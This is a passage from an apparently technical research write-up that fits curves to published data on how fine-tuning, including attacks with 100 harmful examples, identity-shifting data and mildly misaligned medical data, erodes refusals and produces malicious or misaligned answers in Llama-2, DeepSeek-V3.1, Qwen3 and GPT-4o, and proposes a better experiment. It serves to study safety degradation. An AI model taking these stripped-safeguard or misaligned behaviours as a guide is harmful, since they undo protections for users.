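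In this series, about half of the requests had flipped by epoch 5. That rules out a harmfulness rate that grows in proportion to training time, which would have reached 12% by then, or with the square of training time, which would have reached 20%. It also rules out all requests flipping at once. None of the four curves fits epoch 10, so the rise must have slowed after epoch 5.

### Other series with published values

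Few other papers report enough values to repeat this calculation. The exponents below come from the rise above the starting value, with 95% margins where the number of test requests allows an estimate (own calculation). For the run tested at steps 2, 4 and 6, the margins are based on an assumed 330 requests, the size of the benchmark the same research group built in 2023.

| Run | Interval | Apparent exponent | What it excludes |
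|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, new identity (Qi and colleagues) | Steps 3 to 5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | A safe period lasting three steps |
| Llama-2, new identity (Qi and colleagues) | Steps 5 to 10 | −0.1 ± 0.1 | Further growth |
| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | Steps 2 to 4 | 1.8 ± 0.3 | A rate growing as the fourth power |
| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | Steps 4 to 6 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | Continued acceleration |
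| Llama-2, database queries | Steps 10 to over 600 | 0.03 | An onset after step 10 |
| Llama-2, conversation summaries | Steps 10 to over 600 | 0.04 | An onset after step 10 |

In the new-identity attack, Llama-2 had reached three-quarters of its highest rate by step 3, the first reported test. A fourth-power curve through that point would give 0.7% at step 1 and 11% at step 2, but there are no published results for those steps, so we can't tell from this series whether the onset was smooth or sudden.

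The run on 100 harmful examples is more informative, but its exponent of 1.8 is not evidence for the quartic law. The law predicts a slope of 2 for sampled replies only when changes are small, and the attack success rate had risen from 22.4% to 76.4%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of harmful replies to all others, are a better guide here. If the original margins follow a logistic distribution and all fall by the same amount, the log-odds rise in proportion to the margin lost. They had risen by 2.9 at step 2 and by 5.4 at step 4, which gives an exponent of 0.9 ± 0.2 (own calculation), whereas the quartic law requires 2. This fits the theory of Springer and colleagues, which predicts that the margin falls almost in proportion to training time on openly harmful data. The run therefore counts against the quartic law for such data only.

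In the medical runs of Park and colleagues, malice scores rise too steeply to fit the fourth-power law. At step 20, the scores were 47 with the strongly misaligned data and 31 with the mildly misaligned data. A fourth-power curve from step 0 to those scores would already have reached 11 and 7 at step 14, where Park and colleagues place the start of the rise. A quadratic curve, which a quartic divergence implies for an average over replies, would have reached 23 and 15 (own calculation). An unreported warm-up could explain part of the discrepancy, because it makes any curve steeper when plotted against steps.

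Exponential growth or a steep edge would fit these runs better, but so would a steady rise in the log-odds of a behaviour that was very unlikely at the start. If the strongly misaligned run scored 1 at step 14 and we treat the score as a percentage chance of malice, a logistic curve through that point and step 20 starts from a probability of about three in ten million (own calculation). That is not absurd for a model trained to avoid malice. Only measuring log-probabilities would show whether the log-odds moved steadily from the first step.

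For DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein report when the gap became significant (after step 8) and its final size (3.06 or 4.42 points, depending on the seed), but no values in between. If the test could detect a gap of somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 points, these figures limit the exponent of a single power law to between about 1.0 and 2.2 (own calculation). A fourth power cannot fit the whole run, because it would put the gap at step 12 below 0.04 points for both seeds. An exponent of 2 is just possible, and so is a delayed straight line.

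An appendix to the same paper gives another reason to doubt onset dates. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil, and counted misaligned answers. The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% of the fully trained version and far above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. About three-quarters of the change under these prompts had therefore happened before the ordinary test detected any (own calculation), so most of that model's apparent delay came from the test. A real delay is more credible for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the "evil" prompt, its early-stopped version gave 45% misaligned answers, compared with 36% after secure code and 74% after full training. With about 240 answers per condition, the 9-point difference between the early-stopped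 and secure-code versions is barely distinguishable from zero (own calculation).

### What a decisive experiment needs

Zloczower and colleagues used the closest existing design. The average given earlier, about 1,300 examples between tests, is misleading because their 21 checkpoints are spaced roughly logarithmically from step 1 to step 3,375. Each checkpoint's step number is about 1.5 times the previous one, and about half the checkpoints fall within the first 60 steps (own calculation). Each test used 1,000 harmful requests, and every attack ran at three peak learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest.

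The experiment can't settle the question, for three reasons. First, the learning rate rose for the first 337 steps, which include about 15 of the 21 checkpoints, so a true slope of 2 would look like a slope of 4 there when plotted against steps. Second, each setting had only one seed. Third, the experimenters measured harmfulness and general ability but not the KL divergence. Still, replotting their existing curves against training time would be an easy first learning-rate test for the four main undefended models and the 24 defended ones.

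The main runs should train on ordinary harmless examples, the case the quartic law is meant to describe. Runs on openly harmful data would serve as a control, since they should give a slope of 2. If the method cannot recover that slope, its results on the harmless data mean little.

**Checkpoints.** The fourth-power approximation holds only up to about 0.4 of the time it takes to lose half the refusals. If half are gone by step 10, it holds for only the first four steps. Cutting the learning rate to a twentieth would move the halfway point to step 200, leaving room for eight logarithmically spaced checkpoints between steps 8 and 80. With an error of 20% in each measurement, the slope would have a margin of error of about 0.2, small enough to tell a slope of 2 from one of 4 (own calculation).

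**KL on refusals.** A quartic divergence grows ten-thousandfold over that tenfold range. In the two-reply example with 99% initial refusal, it would be about two ten-millionths at the first checkpoint (own calculation). Counting replies cannot detect a divergence this small, but comparing the two models' full token probabilities along the original model's refusals can, if the weights are stored with enough digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.02 can only change in jumps of about 0.0001, which is six times a full training step at a learning rate of 0.00002 (own calculation). Rounding could therefore hide early changes and create a threshold that the training itself did not have.

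**Prompts.** Behaviour should be measured at the same checkpoints, but the published test sets are far too small for this. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful at one checkpoint and 2% or 4% are harmful when training time has doubled, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 or 2. Estimating the exponent to within 0.5 takes 4,000 to 5,000 independent replies per checkpoint. With 330 replies, the margin of error is nearly 2 (own calculation). Sampling several replies per request would help, but less than adding the same number of new requests.

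The choice of judge also affects the shape of the curve. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 100 completions from 0 to 10 with two judges. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or 10 to 81% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 39%. The judge that gives more extreme scores would make the same gradual change look more sudden.

Because the onset can shift considerably with the seed, each run needs its own fit. If the standard deviation of the exponent across seeds is 0.5, which is only a guess, the 95% margin of error around the mean exponent is 4.5 with two seeds and 0.4 with eight (own calculation).

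Fine-tuning at three constant learning rates, each half the one before, would show whether the curves coincide when plotted against training time. Using both plain gradient descent and AdamW would distinguish a failure of the theory from an effect of the optimiser.

The analysis can introduce its own errors. Taking logarithms of harmfulness rates forces the analyst to drop checkpoints with no harmful replies. Among the early checkpoints, this keeps only those that happened to score high, so the fitted slope is too shallow. Fitting the counts directly avoids this. A breakpoint search can make a smooth onset look sudden, because it will find a "best" break even in a smooth curve. The analyst should run the same search on simulated smooth curves with the same checkpoints and noise, and accept a break only if it improves the fit to the real data more than it usually does for the simulated data.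 The analyst can also check a fit to earlier checkpoints by using it to predict later ones, provided the later ones still lie within the window.

Such an experiment requires open weights. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to obtain intermediate versions of GPT-4o by splitting the dataset and fine-tuning on the pieces in turn. Small pieces produced no measurable change, and large ones took the model past the transition in one step.

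Even a clean slope of 4 would not identify the mechanism, since replies can change at second order even if the path doesn't bend. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could move the original weights in a straight line along the first gradient, by the distance that gradient flow would cover if it never turned, and compute the KL divergence there. If this does nearly the same damage as real training, curvature coupling is not the cause. If it barely changes the refusals, the bending that Springer and colleagues describe is probably real.
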